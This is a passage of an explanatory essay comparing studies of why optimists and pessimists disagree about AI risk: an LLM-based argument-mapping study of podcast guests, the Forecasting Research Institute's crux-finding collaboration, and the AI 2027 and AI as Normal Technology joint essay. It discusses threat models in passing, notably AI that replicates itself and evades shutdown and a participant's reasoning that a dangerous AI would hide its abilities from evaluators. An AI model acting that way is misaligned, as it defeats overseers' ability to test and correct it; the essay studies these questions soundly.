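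To find disagreements, the models paired optimistic and pessimistic conclusions on the same topic and checked whether one person could hold both. Compatible pairs did not count as disagreements, however much they differed in emphasis. In the other pairs, the models searched for divergences, meaning incompatible claims about the same point.

The models then separated root divergences from derivative ones. A root divergence is a disagreement that would remain if all the others were settled. To test for this, the models predicted whether resolving one divergence between two speakers would make another disappear. If it would, the second was derivative. A pair of speakers can have several root divergences.

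### LeCun and Yampolskiy

Koçak and colleagues illustrate the method with two computer scientists who appeared in separate episodes. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, concluded that people overstate the risk of an AI catastrophe, and that gradual development and countermeasures can keep that risk manageable. Roman Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, any more than they can build a perpetual motion machine.

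LeCun expects AI to improve in small steps. He thinks developers will first build systems as smart as a cat and add guardrails as they work upwards, much as engineers made turbojets safer by refining the design over decades. If some systems go rogue, he argues, people can use good ones against them. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to keep improving and eventually to modify themselves. Such a system could store parts of its code elsewhere, so nobody could be sure of its properties. He adds that an existential catastrophe allows no second chance.

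The models found seven divergences between the two arguments and classified three as roots:

- Will AI advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace? (forecast)
- Can good AI systems counter rogue ones, so that failures are recoverable? (causal)
- New technologies have always prompted countermeasures. Does this pattern extend to disasters that allow no recovery? (factual)

The other four concern whether step-by-step guardrails can guarantee safety, whether developers can reliably build obedience into AI, whether better AI is also more controllable, and whether the turbojet or the perpetual motion machine is the better analogy. According to the models, all four would disappear if the two men agreed on the first root.

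These three questions are easier to investigate than the original arguments, but the list depends heavily on the models' judgement. The second and third roots both set a claim of LeCun's against Yampolskiy's premise that there is no second chance, so they could reasonably count as one. Resolving the first root probably would not settle the four points derived from it. Yampolskiy could accept that AI will advance gradually and still maintain that no amount of gradual work guarantees permanent safety. LeCun could even agree, because a risk can be manageable without any guarantee, as it is with jet engines. Part of their disagreement seems to be about how much assurance is enough, which is a question about the decision rule that is not among the three roots.

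A root divergence also isn't necessarily a crux. A divergence is a root if resolving it would make other divergences disappear, but it is a crux only if resolving it would change someone's conclusion. LeCun's argument has three parallel routes to its conclusion, so he might concede one of the roots and still have enough support to keep it.

### What divides optimists from pessimists about existential risk

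The podcast yielded 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Pairing each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one, and excluding pairs from the same person, gave 9,182 pairs. The models classified 7,526 of these (82%) as real disagreements and found at least one divergence in 7,477.

Simply counting divergences would be misleading, because people who mention many facts have more opportunities to disagree about facts. Koçak and colleagues compared each type's share of the roots with its share of the premises. LeCun and Yampolskiy's arguments contain 23 premises: 12 factual, 7 causal, 3 forecasts and 1 definition. If every premise were equally likely to be disputed, 52% of their divergences would be about facts and 13% about forecasts. Facts and forecasts each account for one root in three, so the two men disagree less about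 facts and more about forecasts than expected.

The table gives the averages for all pairs with at least one divergence, with the share expected from the premises in brackets.

| Type of root | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Factual | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
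| Evaluative | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 29.6% (25.6%) |
| Definitional | 4.0% (5.5%) | 0.2% (2.5%) | 10.4% (4.1%) |

In the debate on existential risk, causal claims and forecasts make up about two-thirds of the roots but less than 40% of the premises. The thousands of pairs are not independent observations, because each conclusion appears in many of them. With this accounted for, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between share of roots and share of premises is 6 to 17 percentage points for causal claims and 11 to 19 for forecasts.

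Facts account for only half as many roots as expected. This may partly reflect how people argue in general, since speakers trying to persuade an audience have good reason to start with facts it already accepts. Facts fall well below their expected share in all three debates, which fits this explanation. The differences between the debates are more informative.

To see what the causal disputes were about, Koçak and colleagues had the models group arguments that relied on the same mechanism. The most common mechanism among pessimists, with 14 arguments by 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. Among optimists, it was that AI has no credible near-term path to superintelligence, with 10 arguments by 10 speakers. Another 6 optimistic arguments held that AI lacks the drives that evolution gave humans, and so has no motive to threaten them.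 These arguments involve two questions that Sullivan and Feldman also identified: whether superintelligence is within reach, which is one axis of their matrix, and how hard it is to align, which they left for later.

### Jobs and human relationships

Optimists and pessimists contradict each other much less often on the other two topics. The models classified 869 of 2,358 pairs about jobs (37%) and 265 of 1,030 pairs about human relationships (26%) as real disagreements. In the remaining pairs, one person could accept both conclusions without contradiction.

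Nearly half the roots of the debate about jobs are forecasts. Optimists expect new kinds of work to replace what machines take over, as has happened before, while many pessimists expect AI to break the pattern because it can also do cognitive work. Future events will settle part of this disagreement, but part of it may be due to when the guests spoke, because the method compares guests who spoke years apart as if they were answering each other. One of the main examples pairs Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, in episode 367 with the investor Ray Dalio in episode 54.

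Altman and Dalio agree that AI or automation will eliminate jobs. Their disagreement stems from two causal questions, whether the gains will be widely shared and whether displaced workers will find new jobs without deliberate policy, and from two value judgments. Altman regards the transition as desirable, whereas Dalio sees a serious threat to social stability. Dalio also thinks a change that benefits people on average can still require emergency action if it harms many of them.

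In the debate about relationships, evaluations and definitions are both somewhat more common among the roots than among the premises, though the sample is small and neither difference is statistically significant. Forecasts are no more common among the roots. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded an AI companion company, reports that 80% of conversations with its chatbot make users feel better immediately. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't challenge her figures, but he prefers real human interaction and objects to replacing it, so better measurements would not settle their disagreement. The definitional disputes concern what counts as genuine connection.

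### How reliable are the machine's maps?

Koçak and colleagues trained two doctoral students to extract arguments by hand from thirty randomly chosen summaries. The students then reviewed what the models had extracted from the same summaries. In the November 2025 version, at least one student was only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains of reasoning, and the students found arguments the models had missed. By June 2026, the models were extracting 200 chains from the same summaries. Both students fully accepted 196 of them and found no invented content.

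This is good evidence that the revised system extracts arguments faithfully from summaries, but weaker evidence that those arguments are faithful to the original interviews, because the models had also written the summaries. The increase from 109 chains to 200 suggests that the number of arguments found in a text depends a good deal on how the system divides them.

The students did not check the later stages, which produced the percentages in the table. For those stages, the paper reports how often the models agreed with one another. In the existential-risk debate, the two models that worked independently found the same conflict 74% of the time and placed it in exactly the same premises 60% of the time. Both matched the final classification of a divergence as root or derivative in 72.5% of cases. This agreement makes random error less of a concern, but it can't reveal a mistake the models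 share.

Some disputes also fit the five types poorly. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that claims about AI destroying humanity are untestable and self-contradictory. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, described step by step how a misaligned system might escape. Koçak and colleagues call the roots of this disagreement "epistemological as much as causal", yet the models classified one argument as factual and the other as causal. The researchers acknowledge that their scheme has no separate category for disputes about what counts as good evidence, so some of the disagreement the table lists under facts or causes may be about standards of proof.

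### Does this mean that values matter little?

Koçak and colleagues conclude that opponents in the debates on existential risk and jobs disagree about how AI will develop and what it will do, not about which outcomes are desirable. They anticipate the objection that speakers often leave their values unstated, so an analysis of transcripts could mistake silence for agreement.

Their first reply is that the models recover unstated values and include them in the comparison. But a model that fills a gap in an argument will usually add a premise that completes it easily, and such premises tend to be uncontroversial. When the historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that AI could destroy the foundations of society, the models added the premise that this would be catastrophically undesirable, which hardly anyone would dispute. People disagree more about how much risk they would accept in exchange for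 great benefits, but an argument about whether AI is dangerous doesn't need a premise about that. In the LeCun and Yampolskiy comparison, the paper describes both men as treating extinction as unacceptable, which is surely true, but neither extracted argument contains an evaluative premise, stated or unstated, so the models had no values to compare.

Their second reply is that the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration reached the same conclusion after months of discussion, which gave hidden values time to surface. This is useful support from a different method, but the collaboration's participants also disagreed about the size of the risk rather than about plans.

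The low figure for values also depends on how root divergences were separated from derivative ones. Among all divergences about existential risk, 16.1% are evaluative, close to the 16.6% expected from the premises. The share falls short only among the roots, because the models classified many disagreements over values as derivative, meaning that they would disappear if the speakers agreed on something else. This is believable in some cases, since a person who comes to think AI is dangerous may also come to see caution as more desirable. However, no human reviewer checked these classifications.

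The choice of podcast probably matters as well. Facts and causal claims make up 69% of premises, which the authors attribute to the programme's scientific and technological focus. Parliamentary speeches on the same subject might contain a different mixture. Within the podcast, optimists and pessimists used similar proportions of each type of premise, including values, once the authors controlled for topic.

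A more serious limit is that most of the conclusions about existential risk concern how dangerous AI is, not what anyone should do about it. Facts, forecasts and causal claims are enough to argue that AI will escape human control, but a recommendation also depends on values and a decision rule. In the paper's main examples, evaluative roots appear where a speaker's conclusion is a recommendation or a value judgement. Dalio wants the authorities to treat displacement as an emergency, and Huberman says human company is better. The arguments of LeCun and Yampolskiy, who disagree about whether people can control AI, have no evaluative roots.

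The same podcast could supply a better test. It yielded 157 conclusions about AI regulation and governance, more than about jobs, but Koçak and colleagues did not compare them in pairs. Matching the 38 they labelled optimistic with the 65 they labelled pessimistic would give up to 2,470 pairs. But the labels record how a speaker feels about AI's risks and effects, and two pessimists may want opposite laws. To find the cruxes between plans, someone would first have to re-sort the conclusions by what each speaker recommends.

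## What did opposed forecasters find when they searched for cruxes together?

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and asked them to find their cruxes themselves over eight weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project and its results. These participants worked together, whereas the people paired in the podcast study had usually never answered each other.

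The joint search for cruxes followed a tournament that the institute ran in 2022 for specialists and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts about world events. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially move either side. Some readers thought the discussion had been too thin. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about AI and had a dozen other questions to deal with.

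### Eight weeks of paired argument

The eleven "sceptics" in the new project came from the 2022 tournament, where each had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and explained the forecast well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that funded the project, recommended people for the "concerned" side. The institute then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists whom it expected to put the risk above 10%, but three of the eleven concerned participants started at 10% or lower.

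Everyone forecast the same "ultimate question", whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined such a catastrophe as either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the world's annual output below $1 trillion, or its population below one million, for at least a million years.

The sceptics prepared by reading essays on AI risk, and most attended question-and-answer sessions with experts who took the risk seriously. Every two weeks, each participant had an hour-long video call with someone from the other side. The two summarised each other's views and then suggested cruxes. Moderators sat in on about 35 of these calls. Participants also continued the debate on an online forum. The median sceptic worked 80 hours, and the median concerned participant worked 31.

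Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, nearly all of them events that might happen by 2030. The institute turned the most promising into 33 questions for quick forecasts of about ten minutes each, and asked for about an hour's work on four more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a public archive of the data, contains three numbers for each person and question: the chance of catastrophe, P(U); the chance that the answer to the crux question is yes, P(C); and the chance of catastrophe if it is, P(U | C). The chance of catastrophe if the answer is no follows from these:

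P(U | not C) = (P(U) − P(C) × P(U | C)) / (1 − P(C)).

Rosenberg and colleagues used the results to assess four possible explanations of the disagreement:

1. The two sides had not engaged with each other's arguments or did not understand them.
2. They expected different things to happen by 2030.
3. They expected different things in the longer term.
4. They had different worldviews, meaning general outlooks on how the world changes and which kinds of argument to trust, held across many subjects.

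### Did the discussion change anyone's mind?

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. But three of the six attributed their change to the political response to AI risk, which picked up that spring after the release of GPT-4, so the discussion does not account for all of the fall from 25% to 20%.

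The two sides had spent weeks on each other's arguments, and each could summarise the other's case well, which counts against the idea that they still disagreed simply because they hadn't talked enough. Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems more accurate, because the sceptics had already encountered these arguments in one long tournament and may have been unusually hard to persuade. Most of the extra reading and expert sessions were also for the sceptics, so the project gave the concerned side less help in understanding the sceptics' view.

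Such an outcome isn't unusual for an adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in one. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as "complicated".

### Value of information

To rank the candidate cruxes, the institute measured each question's value of information, which is how much a person expects its answer to change their forecast on another question. An event that would change the forecast greatly can still have a low value of information if the person thinks it is unlikely.

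Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic measure, since they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. The distance between a new forecast a and an old forecast b is their Kullback–Leibler divergence:

K(a, b) = a × log(a / b) + (1 − a) × log((1 − a) / (1 − b)).

This is zero if the forecast doesn't change. The value of information is the average distance over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is:

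VOI = P(C) × K(P(U | C), P(U)) + (1 − P(C)) × K(P(U | not C), P(U)).

Suppose a person puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and gives a crux question a 20% chance of resolving yes. A yes would lower her forecast to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. With logarithms to base 10, the distances are 0.0536 and 0.0025, so

VOI = 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.0127.

The maximum value a question could have for her is 0.244, the value of knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. This question has about 5% of that value, which is close to the median of 5.3% for each concerned participant's best question. The median for the sceptics was 9.5%, although their forecasts were so low that even certain knowledge would have had little value for them in absolute terms.

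### Two sides with different cruxes

These figures are for each person's favourite question. Questions scored lower across a whole group. The table shows some of these questions, with each group's median forecast and the median value of information as a share of the maximum.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Value, concerned | Value, sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0.00% |
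| Major powers declare war on each other, for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, gather resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Leading superforecasters expect technology that could cause extinction to exist by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 0.00% | 0.45% |
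| The US government requires testing of AI before deployment | 80% | 10% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The concerned participants mostly wanted to know about alignment, while the sceptics wanted to know whether anything could kill everyone and whether AI would seek power, because they doubted both. Evidence that would settle a concerned participant's main uncertainty would therefore often not change a sceptic's mind.

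Rosenberg and colleagues go further and report no overlap between the groups' top cruxes, except for questions about what their own peers would come to think. That is true when questions are ranked by absolute value of information, but when they are ranked by share of the maximum, the question about self-replicating AI comes second for the sceptics and is among the top five for the concerned. The rankings are also fragile because each side had only eleven people. When the team resampled the participants to see how much was due to chance, most of the order among the sceptics' questions turned out to be noise.

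The last row of the table shows why a crux map shouldn't treat every large disagreement as a crux. The two groups disagreed sharply about whether the government would require testing, yet the median person on each side would not have changed their risk forecast either way. Nor would the median person in either group have changed their forecast because of faster American economic growth or a partisan split over AI.

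### Waiting for one's own side to change its mind

Each group's most informative question about events before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median concerned participant would put the risk at 6% if at least three of the five alignment researchers halved their estimates, and at about 32% if they didn't. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the same question would not have changed their estimates either way. But the median sceptic would put the risk at 1% if superforecasters became worried, and at 0.02% if they didn't.

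Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation for this is that participants treated their peers' opinions as a sign of evidence they couldn't yet foresee, though it could also be conformity. A participant might reason that if like-minded people are alarmed in 2030, something alarming has probably happened. One sceptic, asked about alignment researchers changing their minds, wrote that his response would depend on their reasons.

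A crux of this kind is a poor guide to the disagreement because it doesn't identify the evidence. It also tends to push opponents apart. "Riley", a concerned participant (all names are aliases), put the risk at 30%, and would have lowered it to 15% if the alignment researchers relented and raised it to 33.8% if they didn't. "Claire", a sceptic, put it at 0.0000001% and wouldn't have changed her estimate in either case. Both thought the researchers would probably not relent, so the most likely result was a wider gap.

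### Value of discrimination

To measure this effect, the institute calculated each question's value of discrimination, which is how much its answer is expected to narrow the gap between two people's forecasts. The disagreement between forecasts a and b is the sum of the distances in both directions:

D(a, b) = K(a, b) + K(b, a).

The value of discrimination is the current disagreement minus the disagreement expected after the answer:

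VOD = D(now) − [w × D(if yes) + (1 − w) × D(if no)].

The two people may disagree about how likely a yes is, so the weight w is the probability that corresponds to the geometric mean of their odds. The question should bring them closer together if the result is positive and drive them apart if it is negative.

The best shared crux was the one about self-replicating AI. The question was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources, and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. This was the most unifying question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, counting its quick and longer versions together. The median pair on the longer version was "Blake", a sceptic, and "Yael", a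 concerned participant.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake put the chance of a yes at 15% and Yael put it at 31.5%, which makes w about 22%. The question removes 5.35% of their disagreement on the logarithmic measure. Rosenberg and colleagues reduce the 22.7-point gap by that percentage, which leaves 21.48 points. Averaging the gaps in the table directly gives about 21.7. Either way, the best question that 22 people found in eight weeks would be expected to close roughly one point of the gap.

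The gap is expected to narrow only because the likelier answer is no, which would make Yael a little less worried, not because the two would meet in the middle. A yes would widen the gap, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake only slightly more.

Some participants also read the evidence in the opposite way. The forecast of "Ume", on the concerned side, would have dropped from 60% to 3% if the answer had been yes. Ume reasoned that a dangerous system clever enough to do these things would probably hide its abilities or use them, so an AI that openly demonstrated them to evaluators would most likely be aligned.

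### Why one question can explain so little

Part of the reason is that someone with a very low forecast has to expect almost any news to leave it low. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever moving above 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. By the same reasoning, the chance of reaching 20% can be at most 0.5%.

The formula for value of discrimination also means that a question can bring two people together in expectation only if they disagree about how likely the event is. Each person's current forecast is an average of the forecasts they would hold after a yes and after a no, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. If two people give the yes the same probability, the gap they should expect afterwards is therefore at least as large as the gap today. In Blake and Yael's case, weighting the two possible gaps by Yael's 31.5% probability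 of a yes gives an expected gap of 22.7 points, exactly the present gap. The apparent convergence comes from giving weight to Blake's lower probability of a yes.

They must also roughly agree about what the event would mean. Participants in the project did not agree on this when asked about explosive economic growth, defined as world output exceeding its previous peak by more than 15% in some year up to 2070. The median concerned participant put the probability at 43% and the median sceptic at 2%, with no overlap between the groups. But ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had learned to control AI. For the median pair, learning the answer would be expected to widen their disagreement about catastrophe.

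A good shared crux is an event that opponents interpret in the same way but consider more or less likely. These conditions are hard to meet, and the Forecasting Research Institute suspects that people who have such a question would already disagree less. Even when they have one, they still need to work out why they give the event different probabilities. Short-range questions have a further disadvantage, because seventy years remain between 2030 and the end of the century.

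### What the missing combinations could hide

Participants forecast the risk after each event separately, so the project shows only that no single question it tried explains much of the disagreement. It doesn't show that short-term expectations as a whole explain little. Ten questions that each remove 5% of a disagreement might together remove half of it, or barely more than 5% if all ten are signs of the same underlying development.

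Single forecasts can conceal a lot. In a made-up example, two people each put the risk of catastrophe at 0.5%. Both give events A and B a 10% chance each, and both would raise their forecast to 5% if either happened.

| | Forecast now | After A | After B | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person: A and B are independent, and catastrophe requires both | 0.5% | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Second person: A and B always occur together | 0.5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

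The institute's three numbers would be identical for these two people on both questions, but after both events one would be terrified and the other only somewhat concerned.

This matters particularly for the sceptics, who often argued that extinction would require many things to go wrong in sequence. Someone who reasons this way should change their forecast only slightly if one of those things happened, but a lot if several did. The earlier table of plans had the same problem, since changing only one of the beliefs about alignment and international agreement left the recommendation unchanged, while changing both reversed it. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how participants would respond to several surprises at once.

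### Do people know what would change their minds?

Both measures depend on people predicting their own reactions, and the project found reasons to doubt that they can. One question concerned two AI-caused disasters, the second larger than the first. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant predicted they would put the risk at 37% after such events. When the project repeated the question as an hour-long exercise, the median was 17%, which meant the disasters were now mildly reassuring rather than a warning sign. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%.

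The forecasts about policy were similarly puzzling. Concerned participants expected to lower their forecasts only slightly if the United States adopted at least four of twelve proposed AI policies. Their median forecast was 20% if it did and about 23% if it didn't. Within weeks, though, several had lowered their forecasts because politicians and the public were paying attention, including one who went from 60% to 30% partly for that reason. As in Kahneman's experiments with Anne Treisman, people's sincere predictions about what would change their minds were unreliable.

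### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups' forecasts looked much closer when the institute asked about a wider set of outcomes over a longer period. These included extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in the median country's life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10, from a recent level of about 5.7.

| When one of these outcomes occurs | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
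|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies a 40% chance of a bad outcome for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to almost 40% instead, because medians of separate answers need not be consistent. Both groups also thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median probability was 88% in the concerned group and 90% among the sceptics.

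The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics thought that a long tail of tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy what it had built. They also doubted that AI would acquire goals that gave it a reason to kill everyone, and that it could do so.

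This is good support for the explanation from long-term expectations, but 30% and 40% are close partly because each total combines different kinds of outcome. Before 2100, the concerned group's largest worry in the set was AI deliberately causing extinction, which they put at 12% and the sceptics put at 0.02%. The sceptics' largest worry was people using AI to make life miserable, for example through a global surveillance state, at 4%. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary made a related complaint about the focus on extinction. This reader was about as worried as the concerned group in general but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes.

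The timing also matters for plans. If most of the danger lies after 2200, a government has much less reason to halt AI development now, because later governments will have time to learn and act.

### The worldview hypothesis

Because short-term questions explained so little of the disagreement, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for differences that weren't specific to AI. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and elaborate theories about the future usually fail. Concerned participants tended to start from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and they were more willing to follow a theoretical argument through several steps. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. For sceptics it was that humanity would die out after surviving for hundreds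 of thousands of years, while for concerned participants it was that humanity would survive alongside something much cleverer.

"Teshi", a concerned participant, noticed that the two sides were making the same calculation. Sceptics multiplied the probabilities of the things that must go wrong for humanity to perish, while the concerned multiplied the probabilities of the things that must go right for it to survive. With five independent steps at 50% each, the product is about 3%, which is the chance of extinction for a sceptic and the chance of survival for a concerned participant. Neither side can use this arithmetic to show which outcome should count as the default.

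The distrust between the groups also supports this hypothesis. If they disagreed only about particular facts about AI, sceptics should have given some weight to a change of mind among the other side's experts, but most gave it none. The 2022 tournament partly supports the hypothesis too. Specialists there gave higher estimates than superforecasters for every extinction risk, including nuclear and biological ones, which suggests a general difference in outlook. But the difference was much larger for AI, so something about AI itself must explain the rest.

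The worldview explanation was tested least directly of the four. The researchers inferred worldviews from what participants wrote about AI, and did not test whether the same people would divide the same way when forecasting unrelated subjects. They mention professional training, personality and social incentives as possible sources of the difference, but did not measure their effects. What they call a worldview may also include specific beliefs about AI that nobody managed to turn into a question that could be answered by 2030.

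### Forecasts without policies

The institute grouped people by their probability of catastrophe and measured every crux by its effect on that probability. Two concerned participants began and ended the project at 30%, but the institute did not ask what governments should do, so the results don't show whether they wanted the same policy. If one favoured an international halt and the other a race by the most careful developer, the institute would still have recorded them as agreeing.

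One question close to the choice between plans was whether, by 2030, there would be an enforced international agreement to stop or pause AI capabilities research for at least six months. The median concerned participant put the risk at 9% with such an agreement and about 22% without one. The median sceptic put it at 0.09% with an agreement and 0.10% without. If these were the p and q of the earlier calculation, delay would save about 13 percentage points by the concerned participant's figures and 0.01 by the sceptic's.

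But most participants seem to have forecast the risk in the kind of world where the event happens, not the event's own effect on the risk. In a world with an enforced pause, governments have learned to cooperate and take the danger seriously, and either change could lower the risk even without the pause. Or a frightening accident could have led to the agreement, which would raise the forecast. Someone deciding whether to support a pause needs to know what the pause would change, and Rosenberg and colleagues caution that their conditional forecasts don't measure this.

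At least one sceptic wrote that "there should be no difference in the policy response" whether the chance that 60% of humanity would die was 1% or 25%, because both probabilities were far too high.

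## What happened when the authors of rival plans wrote down what they agree on?

The Forecasting Research Institute gave its participants questions, moderators and a timetable. In 2025, two teams of authors with opposed views of AI tried a less structured approach. Some of them met to look for near-term disagreements, found no strong ones, and later published a list of things they agreed on.

### Two causal stories

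Both teams had published their views in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, is a detailed scenario in which companies automate AI research and soon afterwards develop superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* appeared two weeks later.

In *AI 2027*, AI systems that can do AI research build better systems, which do the research better still. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project expects this loop to begin within two to ten years and to produce systems that can get past most remaining obstacles. Slow adoption by hospitals or courts would not hold the loop back, because the adopters that matter most are the AI companies themselves, governments and armed forces.

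In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe four stages through which AI has its effects, and the last two depend on people other than developers. Developers have to create a new capability and then build useful products from it. People have to learn to use the products, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit. Many of these limits lie outside the technology, so an AI that improved its own design could not remove them.

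### A failed search and a joint essay

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a closed workshop on the automation of AI research. Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team and the machine learning researcher Nicholas Carlini attended. They spent the workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were all surprised to find none.

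Carlini then brought the two teams together and wrote the first draft of a joint essay based on his conversations with them. The others rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Of its eleven points, five are mainly forecasts and six bear on policy.

The forecasts turn on "strong AGI", meaning roughly AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and cheaper. Both teams expect AI to behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and they agree that things would not be normal if it arrived within the next decade. They think it probably won't arrive before 2029. They consider it possible that AI will match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. None of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably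 book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They also expect AI to matter at least as much as the internet. (The AI Futures Project has since put actual progress at about 65% of its scenario's pace in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), and at 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).)

Part of this agreement comes from the wording, because people with very different probabilities can all accept that something is "possible" or will "probably not" happen. In November 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and their colleague Eli Lifland's was 2035, so the team agreed with the statement about 2029 "only barely".

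People can agree on such a sentence and still choose opposite policies, as a made-up example shows. One person gives strong AGI a 45% chance of arriving before 2029 and another gives it 1%, so both can sign the sentence "strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029". Both also think that its arrival would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that a delay would halve this risk. If catastrophe counts as a loss of 100 and delay as a loss of 2, as in the earlier calculations, delay prevents an expected loss of 2.25 by the first person's estimate and 0.05 by the second's, so only the first would choose to delay.

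### Shared policies

On policy, both teams want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to evaluate models during and after training, and governments to employ people who can track the industry. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers. They would keep today's AI from controlling critical systems such as nuclear weapons and data centres, and they would treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Both think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good.

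The last point concerns an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. Only the *AI 2027* team expects one, but both teams say that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous and that governments should watch for it. They can agree because openness about AI development has benefits even if no explosion happens.

Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in their guide that this kind of agreement matters more than agreement in beliefs, since even the easy policies will be hard to carry out. That is a good reason to write such a list, but the list is a poor way to find cruxes. None of its eleven points deals with a halt, a treaty to slow development, or limits on who may have powerful models. A person could accept all eleven and favour either Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience approach or the verified slowdown that the AI Futures Project proposed the following year.

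In an earlier reply, the AI Futures Project describes Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents". The joint list covers the 75%, and the reply attributes the remaining opposition to trade-offs. As the AI Futures Project reads them, Narayanan and Kapoor tend to worry less about existential risk when reducing it would mean sacrificing something else, such as economic growth. The AI Futures Project wants governments to weigh such sacrifices against the possibility that AI will be the greatest challenge humanity has ever faced.

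### Disagreements in the qualifications

The joint essay does record many disagreements, mostly in the sentences and footnotes that qualify each shared statement.

| Shared statement | *AI 2027* authors add | Narayanan and Kapoor add |
|---|---|---|
| AI may soon match experts on most benchmarks | Some benchmarks are important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research | Benchmarks are poor measures of real work, and people will outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years |
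| AI may still fail at simple errands in 2029 | Developers will probably fix these flaws within 10 years | This will probably take much longer |
| Strong AGI within a decade would not be normal | Automated research would speed up progress towards it dramatically | Building it requires feedback from the real world, which limits the pace |
| Alignment is unsolved | Solving it is extremely important, because other controls will fail against superhuman AI | Other controls will help to manage AI's effects |

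The disagreements in the first three rows have a common source. *AI 2027* predicts that success in the laboratory will carry over to the wider world fairly quickly, while Narayanan and Kapoor think conditions outside the laboratory will keep determining the pace of change. The disagreement in the fourth row also depends on whether people can control an AI system whose goals they don't trust.

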